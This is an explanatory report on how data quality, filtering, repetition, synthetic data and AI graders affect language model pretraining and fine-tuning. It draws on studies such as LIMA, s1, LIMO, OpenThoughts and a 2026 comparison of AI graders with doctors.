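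Patel and Han measured how much such improvements have helped. They took public datasets and public recipes for building and training models from each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models using different combinations of dataset and recipe, then compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. The 2019 dataset, OpenWebText, contained about nine billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 datasets included Ultra-FineWeb, whose developers trained a classifier to predict which text would improve a model.

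At a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOPs, better data reduced the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so the newer text helped both old and new recipes.

Most of the gain from data was probably due to quality. With 10¹⁹ FLOPs, a developer following the 20-token rule would train a model of about 290 million parameters on about 5.8 billion tokens. Even the 2019 dataset holds more than that, so the later datasets' greater size would have made little difference. Improving the quality didn't require experts to read the pages. Patel and Han also relay AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that much of the work of improving datasets consists of trying one and seeing how the model performs, which AI systems could do themselves.

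The factor of 12 may not hold for frontier models, whose training takes tens of millions of times more computing. Patel and Han expect small models to gain most from careful selection because they have little capacity to spare. Benchmark scores may also overstate the benefit of filtering. Mohri and colleagues cite evidence that classifier filtering can raise these scores without lowering the loss on text that people regard as high quality. A filter that favours pages resembling exam questions could have this effect.

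A filter can also be too selective. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) concludes that filtering helps mainly by removing bad text in bulk, and that a tiny "golden" subset makes poor pretraining data because it is not diverse enough. A small, excellent collection is more useful for training the filter, and hired experts could help with this. At three minutes a page, they could grade 10,000 pages in 500 hours, which would cost $50,000 at $100 an hour, and a classifier could then apply their judgement to the whole web. That is a tiny fraction of the budget for a frontier training run. Any lab could afford it, and a language model's grades may work nearly as well.

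### Repeating and rewriting

A lab that filters strictly has to train on the remaining text several times. Repetition helps for a while because a model does not learn everything from a page in one pass, but Muennighoff and colleagues found diminishing returns after about four passes.

Some experiments favour repeating data. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) compared strict and loose selection of German web text and found that, at small scale, repeated passes over strictly filtered text were more efficient than training on as many different pages as possible. This is useful to developers of German models, who have less text to choose from than developers of English ones, but the study leaves open whether the result holds at the scale of a frontier lab.

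Text can also repeat within a dataset unintentionally, for example when thousands of sites carry the same licence terms. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) examines how this wastes computing. Its models had between 34 and 344 million parameters, and repeated material made up a tenth of their training tokens. The remedy is to remove duplicates, though according to the paper, a careless filter could also discard useful text in rarer languages because it looks repetitive.

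Developers can also get more from a limited supply of text by rewriting it. They have a language model restate a web page, perhaps as a textbook passage or a set of questions and answers. Training on several versions exposes the new model to the same facts in different words, which should be harder to memorise than identical copies. Labs also use models to generate preference pairs for post-training, but those pairs add the model's judgement, whereas a rewritten page is meant to carry information already published.

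Researchers disagree about how to count rewritten text. Under Subramanyam and colleagues' broader definition of quality, generated text lowers Q. Mohri and colleagues suggest that it may act as additional high-quality tokens, which would make strict filtering sensible for longer. Both could be right about different text. A rewrite adds useful variety if it preserves the facts. But if a summary of a contract changes "may terminate" to "must terminate", the model learns something false, and a filter that scores style would miss the error because the summary is well written.

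### Why the best filter depends on computing

The exchange rate from the damaged-text experiments helps explain why a filter can be right for one lab and wrong for another. Suppose half of the 240 trillion tokens in DCLM-Pool were as useless as the damaged samples. A lab that can train on only 30 trillion tokens should filter, because 30 trillion drawn at random from the pool would be worth only about 15 trillion clean tokens. Filtering with RefinedWeb would leave about 31 trillion better tokens, enough for a full run without repetition.

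The tradeoff is different for a lab with enough compute to train on 240 trillion tokens. The unfiltered pool is worth about 119 trillion clean tokens. RefinedWeb's filtering discards a great deal of good text along with the bad, leaving 31 trillion tokens that the lab would have to repeat nearly eight times.

Mohri and colleagues tested this directly. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from the pool and made five filtered versions of it with the filters in the table above. They trained models of several sizes on each version for varying lengths of time and measured average loss on three sets of text. Two of these sets were FineWeb-Edu and a collection of generated textbook-like passages, so the test favoured the kind of text that filters select.

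The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did worse on the unfiltered text than on four of the five filtered versions, and longer training seemed unlikely to change that. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered text was the worst choice at low computing budgets but beat all five filtered versions after enough training. The comparison with DCLM-Baseline is the least informative, because that filter left only about 14 million tokens, which a model has to repeat very many times.

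They then added junk to the sample, in one experiment using other web pages with the words in random order, in amounts up to eight times the original text. Any amount made the 15-million-parameter model worse. A 330-million-parameter model, after about 11 billion tokens of training, did better with the shuffled pages than without them, except in the eightfold mixture. A shuffled page still shows which words tend to appear together, and a large enough model can apparently learn this while still learning normal word order.

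False statements are a different kind of bad data. Mohri and colleagues expect a model to learn the wrong capital of France if enough pages give it. They used GPT-5 mini to check web pages on topics from a standard exam-style benchmark, and found at least ten times as many pages supporting the correct answer as contradicting it. In astronomy, the averages were 2.03 supporting and 0.14 contradicting. The ratio may be lower in law, because a well-written page can state a rule that a court or legislature has since changed. An expert would notice the outdated rule, but a spam filter would not.

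Finally, Mohri and colleagues estimated when a real lab should stop filtering. For a model with a billion parameters, unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb after one pass through a pool of 670 million tokens, about three passes through 2 billion and about ten through 10 billion. A pool 15 times as large therefore needed roughly 150 times as much computing to overtake RefinedWeb. Larger models needed fewer passes. Extending the trend to all 240 trillion tokens, they predict that the unfiltered pool becomes the better choice at about 10³⁰ FLOPs.

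They put the largest known pretraining runs near 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, 2,000 times less, and cite a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030. If these figures are right, filtering will remain worthwhile for the rest of the decade, although the best filter should become looser as compute budgets grow. The date is very uncertain because the prediction extrapolates from results on at most ten billion tokens to a pool 24,000 times as large. The prediction also covers only RefinedWeb, and someone may invent a filter that discards less of the good text.

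Smaller models are cheaper to run, so labs also train them on many more tokens than the 20-token rule recommends, up to 100 times as many according to Patel and Han. Labs therefore use up filtered text faster and lose more by filtering aggressively.

### The record of pretraining loss

Frontier labs rarely publish their losses, but OpenAI did in November 2026. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that labs use loss as a shared measure of progress to inform safety standards. He released figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on code from OpenAI's codebase that the company had kept out of training.

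METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, fitted two straight lines to the figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so its yearly fall went from about 2% to about 14%.

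Better data may have caused some of this drop in loss, but neither OpenAI's chart nor METR's fit can show how much, because both relate loss to date. In terms of the scaling law, the loss could have fallen because of a larger N, a larger D, a higher Q or a training method that changed the constants. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart with compute instead of date, which would at least separate bigger training runs from more efficient ones. He suggests that some future gains may come from choices such as how much code to include in the training text. Such a choice would have an exaggerated effect on this loss because the test consists of code, and a lab that doubled the share of code could lower the loss without improving the model's grasp of other subjects, such as contract law.

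Another explanation comes from gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, who guesses in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI fixed problems that had kept it from scaling up pretraining for two years, applied the research that had accumulated meanwhile, and then used much more computing power. This would explain the sudden change without any special improvement in data, although two years of research could well include better data filters.

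The slow period may also be partly a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, have similar losses, and that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer splits the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each token is harder to predict, so the average loss per token can rise even if the model has improved. The chart may not correct for this, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. Mowshowitz still doubts that the overall shape is a measurement error.

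Anthropic followed with its own curve in December, which also falls over time. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, a reasoning model, had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3. Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

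## Do a few excellent examples beat many ordinary ones in fine-tuning?

A lab can pay experts to write every demonstration for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), though no lab could pay them to read all its pretraining text. If each demonstration takes a lawyer an hour at $100, a thousand cost $100,000 and a hundred thousand cost $10 million. Some well-known papers argue that about a thousand good demonstrations are enough, but others have found that models keep improving with far more.

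### A thousand answers for a chatbot

The argument for small sets goes back to *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an experiment led by researchers at Meta. The team fine-tuned LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 pairs of prompts and answers. They took 750 from highly rated answers on the Stack Exchange forums, how-to articles on wikiHow and stories on Reddit. They wrote another 200 themselves and drew the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts varied widely, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant. The answers averaged nearly 700 tokens, compared with 38 for InstructGPT's demonstrations.

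Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other models. The most direct comparison was with a second copy of LLaMA that the team had trained on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 examples with answers from an OpenAI model. The workers preferred LIMA's answers to that model's more often than the reverse. They judged LIMA at least as good as GPT-4 on 43% of the prompts and preferred GPT-4 on the other 57%. The researchers also read 50 of LIMA's answers themselves and rated half as excellent, while six failed to do what the prompt asked.

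Zhou and colleagues looked for the reasons with a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model, whose answers ChatGPT scored from 1 to 6. Training on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers led to scores half a point higher than training on 2,000 unfiltered ones. Stack Exchange also worked better than wikiHow, whose articles are all how-to guides. But training on up to 16 times as many filtered answers brought no visible improvement.

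A few well-targeted examples, however, helped a lot. LIMA's training set contained no conversations, and the model often lost track of what had been said earlier in one. Adding 30 conversations raised the share of excellent replies from 45% to 76%.

### The same idea in mathematics

Competition mathematics requires long chains of correct steps, whereas everyday questions mostly require a suitable style. Developers often used more than 100,000 examples to teach a model this kind of mathematics, but in early 2025 two teams tried using about a thousand. Both started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, and trained it on reasoning traces, which are written solutions that include the lengthy reasoning before the answer. Most such traces come from a stronger model, known as the teacher.

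In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions and had a Google model, Gemini Flash Thinking, answer them. They removed badly formatted questions and any that either of two Qwen models could solve, which left 24,496. From these they picked 1,000 across 50 subjects, favouring questions with long reasoning traces. The table compares this selection with other ways of using the same collection. MATH500 has 500 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 PhD-level science questions.

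| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| 1,000 at random | 36.7% | 90.6% | 52.0% |
| 1,000 spread evenly over subjects | 26.7% | 91.2% | 54.6% |
| The chosen 1,000 | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| All 59,000 | 53.3% | 92.8% | 58.1% |

The model trained on the chosen thousand examples scored about as well as the one trained on all 59,000, and training took seven hours of GPU time instead of 394. However, the AIME exam has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect of using the full collection ran from 13 points worse to 20 points better. The result is good evidence that selecting examples works better than picking them at random, but it only weakly supports the claim that the other 58,000 were useless.

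The selection also reduced the computing needed for training, but not the data the team had to collect, since it needed traces for all 59,000 questions before it could favour the long ones. Collecting that many is affordable when a model writes them. A lab that hired lawyers to write 59,000 demonstrations and trained on 1,000 would have saved almost nothing, because it would still have paid for all of them.

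In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) were even more selective. They started with tens of millions of problems and discarded those that a small mathematics model could solve in a few attempts. They then removed those that the best reasoning models solved too often and balanced the subjects, which left 817 problems. The solutions came from official answer keys, human experts and models such as DeepSeek-R1. The researchers studied the correct solutions and preferred those that explained the difficult steps fully and included frequent checks of the work.

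| Training set | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | – | 16.5% | 79.4% | 49.9% |
| NuminaMath (sample) | 100,000 | 6.5% | 59.2% | 32.3% |
| OpenThoughts, first version | 114,000 | 50.2% | 80.6% | 58.3% |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1% | 94.8% | 72.8% |

Fine-tuning on the NuminaMath examples made the model much worse than it had been before, so a large set can do harm. LIMO's lead over OpenThoughts on AIME is only about two problems, though its lead on MATH500 is harder to dismiss. Comparisons between papers need even more caution, because the two teams report 16.5% and 26.7% for the same untuned model on the same exam.

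### Bringing out what the model already knows

Zhou and colleagues explained their result with what they called the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning only teaches it which style and format to use. On this view, pretraining has already exposed the model to sound advice about termination fees, along with plenty of forum arguments, and demonstrations make it more likely to give the advice. A few demonstrations may be enough because they do not have to teach contract law.

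Both mathematics teams offer a similar explanation. They think the Qwen model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematical reasoning, and that the traces taught it to reason at length and check its work. Ye and colleagues call this eliciting an ability rather than creating one.

If they are right, the same examples should do much less for a model that lacks the underlying ability. Ye and colleagues tested this by training an older Qwen model of the same size, whose pretraining included less and poorer mathematics and code, on the same 817 examples. The older model scored 10.0% on AIME and 60.4% on MATH500, compared with 57.1% and 94.8% for the newer one. The result fits the prediction well, but both models had already been through their developer's own post-training, so the difference may not be due to pretraining alone. LIMO's 817 examples also supplemented that earlier fine-tuning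 rather than replacing it.

The expert data a buyer needs depends on what the model already knows. A few hundred demonstrations may be enough if the model knows the law on termination fees but answers questions about it vaguely. If a legislature changed that law after pretraining ended, even a thousand well-written replies won't teach the model about the change unless they mention it.

Fine-tuning can teach some new facts, though. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) collected 100 news events that happened after a model's pretraining. They found that a model learned and used such facts better if it had first been fine-tuned on multi-step question answering. They conclude that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification. All three did this work at Scale AI, which sells post-training data and would lose business if a thousand examples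 were always enough.

### Where more examples keep helping

The same paper suggests why LIMA stopped improving with more data. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of new problems, and the mathematics copy solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared the same answers using LIMA's judging instructions, it preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's 0.24%. This kind of judge favors a pleasant, chatty answer even if the arithmetic is wrong, so LIMA's own tests may have measured mainly conversational style, which a few examples can teach.

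They then varied the number of examples and sorted the mistakes. Formatting errors had mostly gone after 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling up to the full 7,500. Across mathematics, coding and other tasks, accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as

P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b depends on the model and the task. If b were 4, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.8, from 40% to 71%, for instance. The formula has to fail eventually, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, but in these experiments it held well past LIMA's thousand.

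The largest public study of the question, *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), points the same way. The team ran over 1,000 experiments on building sets of reasoning traces, then scaled up their best recipe to 1.2 million examples. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on this third version of their dataset gave better results than fine-tuning it on either LIMO or an improved version of the s1 set. Performance rose with each generation of their work. On AIME 2025, models scored 12.7% after 17,000 examples, 25.3% after 114,000, 38.7% after about a million and 53.3% after 1.2 million.

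That last step added only a fifth more examples but almost 15 points, so volume cannot explain the gain. The recipe had also changed, and included a new teacher. Such choices made a large difference in Guha and colleagues' other experiments, which held the number of examples at 31,600. Programming questions from the best source led to an average of 27.5 on coding tests, while those from one of the weakest sources led to 7.0. Using the best one or two sources worked better than mixing eight or sixteen, which counts against the view that more variety is always better.

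They also got more from each question by having the teacher answer it up to 16 times. At that rate, 1.2 million examples require only 75,000 questions. Discarding wrong answers did not significantly improve results. Muennighoff and colleagues also kept wrong answers, and their grader marked only 53.6% of the answers in the chosen thousand as correct. A failed attempt at a hard problem may still demonstrate useful habits, such as trying a second method. This may not hold for legal advice, where the model might learn the wrong rule.

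Results conflict even for the same datasets. *Input-Time Scaling* (2025) labels LIMO's data high quality and OpenThoughts data low quality, then trains a 32-billion-parameter model on each. The model trained on OpenThoughts data had the higher average score under all four ways of prompting it (68.8 against 61.6 under one of them). With a 7-billion-parameter model, each dataset gave better results on some tests. The 32-billion-parameter result reverses Ye and colleagues' ranking, so LIMO's lead evidently depends on details of the set-up.

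Li and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these findings in their 2026 survey of more than 150 studies and reports on reasoning data. A small set can work well if most of its examples are problems that the model can nearly solve. A larger set is needed if such problems are rare, or if the data has to serve several subjects or several models. Li and colleagues reviewed public work and did not rerun any of the experiments or see the labs' private data.

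On this account, a frontier lab can accept the LIMA result and still buy a lot of data, because its model has to review contracts, read X-rays, prepare tax returns and do hundreds of other jobs. A thousand demonstrations for each of 300 jobs would be 300,000 demonstrations.

Li and colleagues also warn that data for agents can be too clean. If an editor removes every failed step from the records of an agent's work, the model gets no examples of noticing a mistake and recovering from it. A demonstration in which the agent opens the wrong draft of a contract, notices and goes back may be more useful than a flawless one.

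### Two specialised experiments from 2026

Both 2026 studies concern subjects that general models handle badly, which makes them a useful check on results from mathematics. In *IKS-Instruct*, Singaravelu, Muruganantham and colleagues (2026) built a dataset for teaching with traditional Indian methods of recitation, textual analysis and arithmetic. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three versions of it, and five language models scored the answers from 0 to 10. The median score was 6.33 with about 20,000 examples, 6.39 with 13,882 and 6.12 with a heavily pruned 7,130.

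The larger version had added about 6,000 examples, but many were machine-written arithmetic demonstrations, a type with a 67% error rate before filtering, so it is unsurprising that they didn't help. The pruned version's poor result is more surprising because its examples had passed stricter checks. Singaravelu and colleagues estimate that a model needs roughly 200 to 500 good examples of each technique. The pruned version averaged only 174 across 41 techniques, so pruning may have left too few examples of each technique while removing errors.

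That explanation is only a guess, because the versions differ in other ways. About 61% of the mid-sized version was in Tamil, a far larger share than in the full dataset, and almost a quarter of the pruned version was new material. The researchers call the ranking indicative, since gaps of 0.1 to 0.3 points are small compared with the noise in the judges' scores.

In the other study, *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to refuse harmful requests in Hausa, a West African language. They machine-translated 10,000 English examples, each with a prompt, a good answer and a worse one, and people corrected 3,000 of the translations. The researchers trained on the corrected examples alone, then on all 10,000.

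The 7,000 uncorrected examples helped a lot in SFT, which uses only the good answers. The share of harmless prompts that the model wrongly refused fell from 40.5% to 24.5%, and the score for the language of its refusals rose from 0.24 to 0.35 on a scale of 0 to 1. The researchers then continued with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses both answers, and the additional data made almost no difference. Wrong refusals were at 11% either way, and the language score was 0.02 with the corrected examples and 0.04 with all of them.

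The formula for DPO helps explain this. For each pair, training tries to reduce

−log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

Here π is the probability that the model gives an answer, π₀ is that probability before preference training, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. As before, y⁺ is the better answer to prompt x and y⁻ the worse one. Preference training depends only on the contrast between the two answers. Machine translation tends to soften harmful language, and in the uncorrected pairs both answers were usually safe, so the model had little contrast to learn from, though the translated good answers were still worth imitating.

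The formula also explains the poor Hausa, because it doesn't reward fluency in itself. If training halves the probability of the good answer and cuts the probability of the bad one to a tenth of what it was, the quantity falls, even though the model has become less likely to write the good answer.

This was also a small study, with one model, 500 harmful prompts, 200 harmless ones and a single AI judge. The judge was not very reliable on facts. *Dahu* is a Hausa food made from millet, but one model said it was an organisation that looks after animals, and the judge rated that answer helpful and high-quality. The researchers never trained on 3,000 uncorrected examples or on 10,000 corrected ones, so their results do not show how much the human corrections helped.

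### Did quality make the difference?

A study can attribute a result to the quality of the answers only if it changes that quality while holding constant the number of examples, the difficulty and variety of the questions, and the strength of whoever wrote the answers. Most of the comparisons don't do this.

| Comparison | What stayed the same | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| LIMA and Alpaca | Starting model | Number, questions, who wrote the answers |
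| Filtered and unfiltered Stack Exchange answers, in Zhou and colleagues | Starting model, number, website | Readers' ratings, length, style, choice of questions |
| LIMO and OpenThoughts, in Ye and colleagues | Starting model | Number, subjects, difficulty, who wrote the answers |
| Chosen and random thousand, in Muennighoff and colleagues | Starting model, number, teacher | Difficulty, subjects, length |
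| Versions of IKS-Instruct | Starting model | Number, languages, topics, error rate |
| Hausa examples with and without the uncorrected ones | Starting model, source, translation software | Number, share corrected by people |

The filter in the Stack Exchange comparison rejected answers shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, as well as any written in the first person, so the comparison doesn't isolate quality. The half-point gain may be partly because the ChatGPT judge gave higher scores to long, impersonal answers.

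Ye and colleagues came closest to a fair test. They sorted solutions to 500 of their problems into five grades by clarity and self-checking, and trained a model on each grade. The model trained on the best solutions scored about 15 points higher on AIME and 12 points higher on MATH500 than the one trained on the worst. All five models used the same problems, so difficulty and variety cannot explain the gap. But the solutions came from people and models of differing ability, and the models trained on better grades wrote longer answers. Length alone can raise scores. Muennighoff and colleagues improved their finished model from 50.0% to 56.7% on AIME 2024 without new data, by adding "Wait" whenever it was about to end its reasoning.

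Difficulty also matters by itself. In another experiment, Ye and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 solve three sets of 500 problems, and training on the hardest set raised the AIME score by 16 points, to 51.5%. That set consisted of past AIME problems, so it also resembled the test most closely. But the same model did best on MATH500 too, which suggests that similarity does not fully explain the gain.

The choice of teacher can matter even more. A week after releasing s1, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced the Gemini traces with new ones from DeepSeek-R1 for the same 1,000 questions. The score on AIME 2025 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, although the gain on AIME 2024 was only two problems. A stronger model is not always a better teacher. Guha and colleagues got better results with QwQ-32B as the teacher than with DeepSeek-R1, even though DeepSeek-R1 scores higher on the tests.

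None of these studies compares careful and hasty work by paid professionals, which is the choice a lab faces when it orders demonstrations. A lab could test this with 2,000 questions about contracts. Lawyers would write a quick answer to each in 15 minutes and a careful one in an hour, for a total of $250,000 at $100 an hour. The lab would then train four copies of its model, one each on 500 quick answers, 2,000 quick answers, 500 careful answers and 2,000 careful answers. Since 500 careful answers cost the same as 2,000 quick ones, comparing those two copies would show which set is the better purchase. The other two copies would show whether that result changes with a smaller or larger budget.

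## Can synthetic data and AI graders replace paid experts?

A lab could have a model write 2,000 answers about contracts, probably for less than $1,000, instead of paying lawyers to write them. Models can also label preference pairs, grade answers and write rubrics. Each of these jobs leaves a different part of the work to people, so success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

### How the substitutes work

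In the simplest case, a model replaces only the labeller. The lab shows it two replies to the clinics' question about the termination fee and asks which is better. Models tend to favour a reply because of where it appears, so the lab asks many times, varies the order and takes the majority answer. The lab can also have people write principles for the model to apply, without anyone having to read the pairs of replies. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) traces this practice to Constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers published in 2022.

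A model can also write the prompts and the replies. The developer might tell it to play a clinic manager with a contract problem, then sample two answers to the question it invents. If the answers come from a stronger model than the one in training, this is distillation, which is how the s1 and OpenThoughts teams got their reasoning traces. Distillation is useful to a lab that is behind, but the lab with the best model can distill only from larger or slower versions of its own.

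An AI grader can check answers against a rubric, but an expert or another model has to write the rubric first. If the answer has a definite form, a program can check it by comparing a number or running software tests. Programs are cheap and consistent, but Li and colleagues caution that they may verify only the final result, which a model can reach by unsound reasoning.

A model can invent its own tasks if it has a suitable checker. Li and colleagues describe one system that uses a Python interpreter to confirm answers, and another that rewards whichever answer most of the model's attempts share. In their view, curation is still needed, but it moves to whatever decides which answers count. Labels that a model produces for itself can also become less accurate as the tasks get harder. Contract law has no equivalent of the interpreter, because no program can confirm that a cap of three months'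 fees is sensible advice.

### What a fixed budget buys

Experiments that compare human and synthetic data usually use the same number of examples of each, which ignores the main attraction of synthetic data, its low price. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) at Georgia Tech instead gave each the same budget. They trained three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5) either to give helpful answers in conversation or to summarise Reddit posts. Each run used SFT on the preferred answers, then DPO on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

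An 8-billion-parameter model generated the synthetic pairs by playing randomly chosen characters and writing conversations or posts, with two candidate answers for each. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model compared the two answers 32 times, and the one it chose most often was marked as preferred. The human pairs came from public datasets. The team estimated that a human pair would cost $1.30 to collect, while a synthetic pair cost 1.02 cents for conversations and 1.94 cents for summaries.

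| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic conversation pairs | Synthetic summary pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | About 9,800 | About 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | About 39,200 | About 20,600 |
| $1,000 | 769 | About 98,000 | About 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

One human pair therefore cost as much as 127 synthetic conversations or 67 synthetic summaries. Nearly all the money for synthetic data went on labelling. Writing the conversations cost about $16, and labelling them cost $1,053 because each label was the majority of 32 votes. A single vote matched the majority 92% of the time, so a developer willing to accept slightly noisier labels could have paid about a twentieth as much.

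Another model, gpt-oss-20b, then judged the trained models' answers to 2,048 test prompts against reference answers. The win rate is the share of prompts on which gpt-oss-20b preferred the trained model's answer. At every budget up to $1,000, synthetic data did at least as well as every human source. A few hundred dollars' worth of synthetic data produced most of the improvement, while $1,000 of the best human data barely changed the models' helpfulness.

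However, the gains from synthetic data soon stopped. Olmo's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when the budget reached $1,000, and 17.5% of its answers broke off mid-sentence, up from 5.5%. All the synthetic examples came from one small generator and one judge, so later examples probably added little new information.

Since $1,000 buys too few human pairs for useful training, Banerjee and colleagues also tried $13,000 of human data to see whether it would catch up with synthetic data. With that much, Llama and Qwen beat their best synthetic results on helpfulness, but Olmo did not. Human data never caught up on summarisation, where Llama's win rate reached 59% with human data and 72% with synthetic data. Small amounts of human data even harmed Qwen, which could already summarise fairly well. Its win rate fell from 41% to 20% after $300 of human pairs, then rose to 52% at $13,000.

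Mixing human and synthetic data did no better, on average, than using the better source alone, and some mixtures did worse than either. The team spent between 95% and 99% of a $13,000 budget on human data and the rest on synthetic data. At 95%, the training set had 9,500 human pairs and about 64,000 synthetic ones. Llama's summarisation score was between 52% and 56% with every mixture. The team did not select which pairs to send to people, though. A lab could send only those on which the AI judge's votes are nearly tied, but the experiment did not test this.

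### Does the result apply to experts?

None of the human data required professional expertise. The helpfulness pairs came from people hired to compare chatbot answers and from the votes of Reddit users. Training on the Reddit data made all three models worse, probably in part because funny or highly visible posts also attract votes. The best source, HelpSteer3, covers several domains, but the team used only the general one.

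The $1.30 price comes from a 2022 paper by Ganguli and colleagues, who spent at least $60,000 on roughly 39,000 to 45,000 conversations in which crowd workers tried to make a model misbehave. A lawyer paid $100 an hour who took five minutes to compare two replies would cost $8.33 per pair, so $1,000 would buy 120 pairs instead of 769. If a model learns no more from a lawyer's label than from a crowd worker's, lawyers are an even worse purchase than this experiment suggests.

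But a lawyer's label may correct mistakes that the AI judge makes every time. Taking 32 votes removes random errors, but if the judge has learned, wrongly, that courts never enforce penalties, all 32 will favour the reply telling the clinics to sign. Training on thousands of such labels will teach the same mistake. The experiment provides no evidence on how often this happens, because it used topics on which ordinary readers can judge the answers.

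The win rate is also an imperfect measure because the judge was a model. To check its judgments, two of the researchers labelled 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, they agreed with each other 80% of the time and with the judge 72% and 76% of the time. On summaries, they agreed with each other only 60% of the time, barely better than chance. The researchers also instructed the judge to rule against any summary that was longer than the post or exposed its reasoning. Untrained models often ramble, so much of the gain may have come from learning to give a short, clean answer.

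The test may also have favoured synthetic data because the synthetic conversations imitated the length and form of a dataset from Anthropic, which also supplied the helpfulness test prompts. This cannot be the whole explanation, because training on Anthropic's human data gave worse results than training on HelpSteer3.

Finally, the generator had already learned from earlier examples written by people and by other models, and the price of a cent or two excludes that cost. The omission doesn't matter to a developer who can download the generator for free, but it does matter to a frontier lab that wants to teach a skill no existing model has. However, such a lab could use a far stronger generator than this 8-billion-parameter one, and Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that a better generator might raise the limit on what synthetic data can achieve.

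### AI graders and doctors

Researchers have compared AI graders with specialists, mostly in medicine and law. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) collected 9,217 scores that doctors had given to answers by clinicians and AI models in earlier studies. They had AI graders use the same rubrics to score answers from five kinds of case. The table shows how often two doctors gave the same score and how often the best of three leading models agreed with the doctors.

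| Cases | Agreement between doctors | Best general model | Did a small grader trained on doctors' scores match the doctors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult published cases (NEJM CPCs) | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) | Yes |
| NEJM Healer cases | 77% | 82% (Claude Opus 4.6) | Yes |
| Real emergency patients | 88% | 91% (Claude Opus 4.6) | Yes |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | 67% | 68% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | No |
| Patient management cases | 95% | 84% (Claude Opus 4.6) | No |

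The table makes the general models look better than they are because it shows the best one for each task, which a lab could identify only by having doctors score some answers first. On the landmark cases, where Gemini matched the doctors, Claude and GPT-5 agreed with them only 28% to 30% of the time. A lab also couldn't simply correct each model for being strict or lenient, because that can change with the type of case. Claude gave the published cases an average of 71%, compared with the doctors' 88%, but scored the emergency cases higher than the doctors did.

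Buckley and colleagues fine-tuned the small grader, PrecepTron, a 32-billion-parameter model, on scored answers from between two and 46 cases per task. For the landmark cases, training on 93 scored answers raised its agreement with the doctors from 46% to 61%. At ten minutes per answer, a doctor would need about 16 hours to score them. Putting scored examples in the prompt worked less reliably than fine-tuning. Each new task still required doctors' judgement, but only a small amount.

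An AI grader that matches doctors' scores is also only as useful as the rubric it applies. On all four landmark cases, GPT-5 earned at least 80% of the maximum score after seeing 50 tokens or fewer of the case. Buckley and colleagues suspect that such rubrics may reward good guesses as well as clinical reasoning.

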